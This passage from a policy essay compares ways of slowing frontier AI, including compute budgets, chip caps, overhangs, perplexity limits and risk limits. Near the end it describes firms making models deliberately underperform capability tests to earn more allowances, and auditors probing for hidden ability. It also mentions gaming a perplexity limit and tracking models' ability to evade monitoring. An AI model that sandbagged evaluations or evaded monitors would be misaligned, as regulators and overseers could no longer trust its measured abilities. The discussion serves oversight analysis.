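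Aguirre describes chips that do only a licensed amount of computation and then need fresh permission from a remote "governor". A regulator could use them to enforce a lifetime total by refusing permission once the total is reached. He thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version, though a budget would also depend on owners being unable to bypass those features for many years.

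### Customers and people with ordinary computers

A per-run limit hardly affects people who use existing models. A research cap might help them, because companies would have to use the freed chips for something else. In Dean and Larsen's example, cutting capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of compute raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. That would probably lower prices and greatly increase the number of agents in use.

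A limit on chip production affects everyone, but it may affect the leading developers last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that developers can expand faster than the world's supply until they have taken up most of it. If the leading developers used 40 percent of the world's AI chips when governments froze the total, they could still grow to two and a half times their size by outbidding everyone else, while hospitals, universities and smaller companies lost their share. Governments could prevent this by allocating permits by country or company, but they would again face the problems of dividing and trading allowances.

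If a compute budget includes the compute used to serve customers, the baseline firm can run its products at full capacity for less than eight months on the 10^27 total.

The AI Futures Project's plan would have little effect on home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers linked together, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its current level, the plan might require tradable permits for them or chips redesigned so that they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten compares the burden on chip companies with the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that the chip industry would go from average regulation to being one of the most regulated industries. It considers the ban on new open-weight models after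 2030 a real loss of freedom. The 16-chip rule of Scher and colleagues would affect more people directly, since a university department with 20 H100s would have to move them to a monitored site.

### What happens when the limit ends

If a government collapses or a treaty lapses, the AI progress that the limit held back may happen all at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang and point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost every way of slowing AI creates one.

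The overhang depends on what firms could accumulate under the limit, and a per-run limit lets them accumulate chips. If the baseline firm's fleet had grown 64-fold by the time a limit of 10^26 FLOP ended, it could do a run 250 times the limit in the next 90 days. That is worth about 0.9 points on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, or 1.7 years of recent progress, not counting any software the firm had developed but couldn't fully use. After a 15 percent research cap ended, a firm could return to its old 66 percent within days and do more than four times as much research.

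Hardware limits leave the smallest overhang, because nobody can switch on chips that don't exist, and new factories take years to build. A compute budget may leave the largest. If the baseline firm cut its computing to a sixth each year but kept its idle chips, it could immediately compute 216 times as fast if the budget were lifted in the fourth year. Governments could reduce the danger by requiring firms to scrap idle chips, but firms would resist, because some would expect the budget to be loosened.

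Saved allowances create a subtler overhang. If a legislature restored balances that had depreciated for three years, they would immediately grow 216-fold. The law could prevent this by letting the regulator relax depreciation only for allowances issued later.

A limit can be worthwhile even if it creates an overhang. Larsen and colleagues argue that the overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the time gained while it was in force, and that governments can often lift a limit gradually. Dean and Larsen's plan depends on that time because governments would have to spend the year agreeing on something better.

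### Limiting the result

Every rule so far restricts something that goes into AI. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting a result. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

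A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks that the general intelligence of today's systems comes mostly from this training in prediction, and that later methods mostly put it to use. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

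Unlike a compute budget, such a limit doesn't need to be adjusted when a new method lets a firm reach the same perplexity with a sixth of the compute, so nobody has to estimate the rate of software progress in pretraining. The milestones also specify when developers may go further, which none of the fixed totals does.

Kaplan welcomed the publication and released Anthropic's figures in return, but objected to using pretraining loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes his three objections. The first objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based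 on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Second, a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the measured loss gets worse but the model doesn't. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models bad aims. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

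History supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A loss limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might constrain progress more now.

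The best estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress comes from open models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading laboratories, a perplexity limit could at most cut the pace of progress to about half its present speed (95 percent confidence interval, about a third to three quarters). Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, especially once companies could improve only the later stages of training.

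Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but think other ways of slowing AI are better. As an example of gaming the limit, they describe a model trained never to output the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so when the letter appears in the test text, −ln(0) is infinite and a highly capable model gets the worst possible score. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to judge whether a new training objective or an odd way of splitting words into tokens was also cheating. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Those researchers could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

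A perplexity limit would also create an overhang, because firms would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Those methods could leak, or all come into use on the day the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit the research that produces them as well.

A compute budget that counts every use does better than the perplexity limit on Kaplan's second and third points. It gives a firm no reason to favour reinforcement learning over pretraining, because a FLOP counts the same in either, and a firm can't reduce its count by making its models look worse. Both rules fall short on the first point, because the perplexity limit misses progress after pretraining and the budget misses progress in methods at every stage.

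Kaplan suggests tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit risk itself. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government might forbid any company to exceed about 1 percent a month. They admit that this is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American aviation rules allow. But under a risk limit, a company could lower its measured risk by choosing safer methods, which would gain it nothing under a compute limit.

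They also say the main argument for limiting inputs is that risk estimates are subjective, so companies will lobby the assessors and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A compute limit applies the same arithmetic to everyone. But they think a constant cut in research compute gains most of its extra time early, when models are less capable, although the time would be much more valuable later.

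### Using several limits together

A compute budget can easily include a per-run limit, and each restricts model size when the other does not. Suppose the baseline firm has a total of 10^27 FLOP that depreciates sixfold a year, and a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP on any one model. On the first day, the per-run limit keeps the largest model to a tenth of what the budget alone would permit. As software improves, that ceiling rises, reaching 10^27 FLOP in today's terms after 15 months. From then on, the budget's depreciation keeps it there. If the per-run limit also fell sixfold a year, the ceiling would never rise above 10^26 FLOP, and the budget would restrict only experiments and running copies.

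A regulator might restrict a firm's total computing almost as well by limiting its chips. A total of 10^27 FLOP over three years equals about 21,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, so a limit of 21,000 chips permits the same amount of computing. The chip limit is easier to check and leaves no idle chips for the firm to switch back on. The firm also can't save unused chip hours, so the regulator needs no depreciation rate. The regulator would still need a per-run limit that falls over time, because with 216-fold better software after three years, the firm's largest 90-day run would equal 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP today. A chip limit doesn't work if the regulator wants computing to stop when the total runs out, because the chips will keep running into the fourth year. It also gives the firm less flexibility. A budget would let the firm do a large run in the first month and then wait, whereas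 21,000 chips need about 110 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Limits could also tighten as AI becomes more capable. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pauses don't give the world the most time when capabilities are most dangerous. He or she recommends layered limits on research compute that change over time, plus a tax on deploying models above a set level of capability. Lifland and colleagues similarly propose that the government adjust the minimum share of compute for customers and safety work as it measures the models.

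The same adjustment would suit a budget that the regulator issues in quarterly instalments. If measured capability rose faster than planned, the regulator would shrink the next instalment, so it would no longer depend entirely on an advance estimate of software progress. But firms would have a strong reason to make their models underperform in tests, since low scores would earn them more allowances. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could often catch this by training a suspect model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. The regulator would have to decide whose budget the compute for that extra training should count against.
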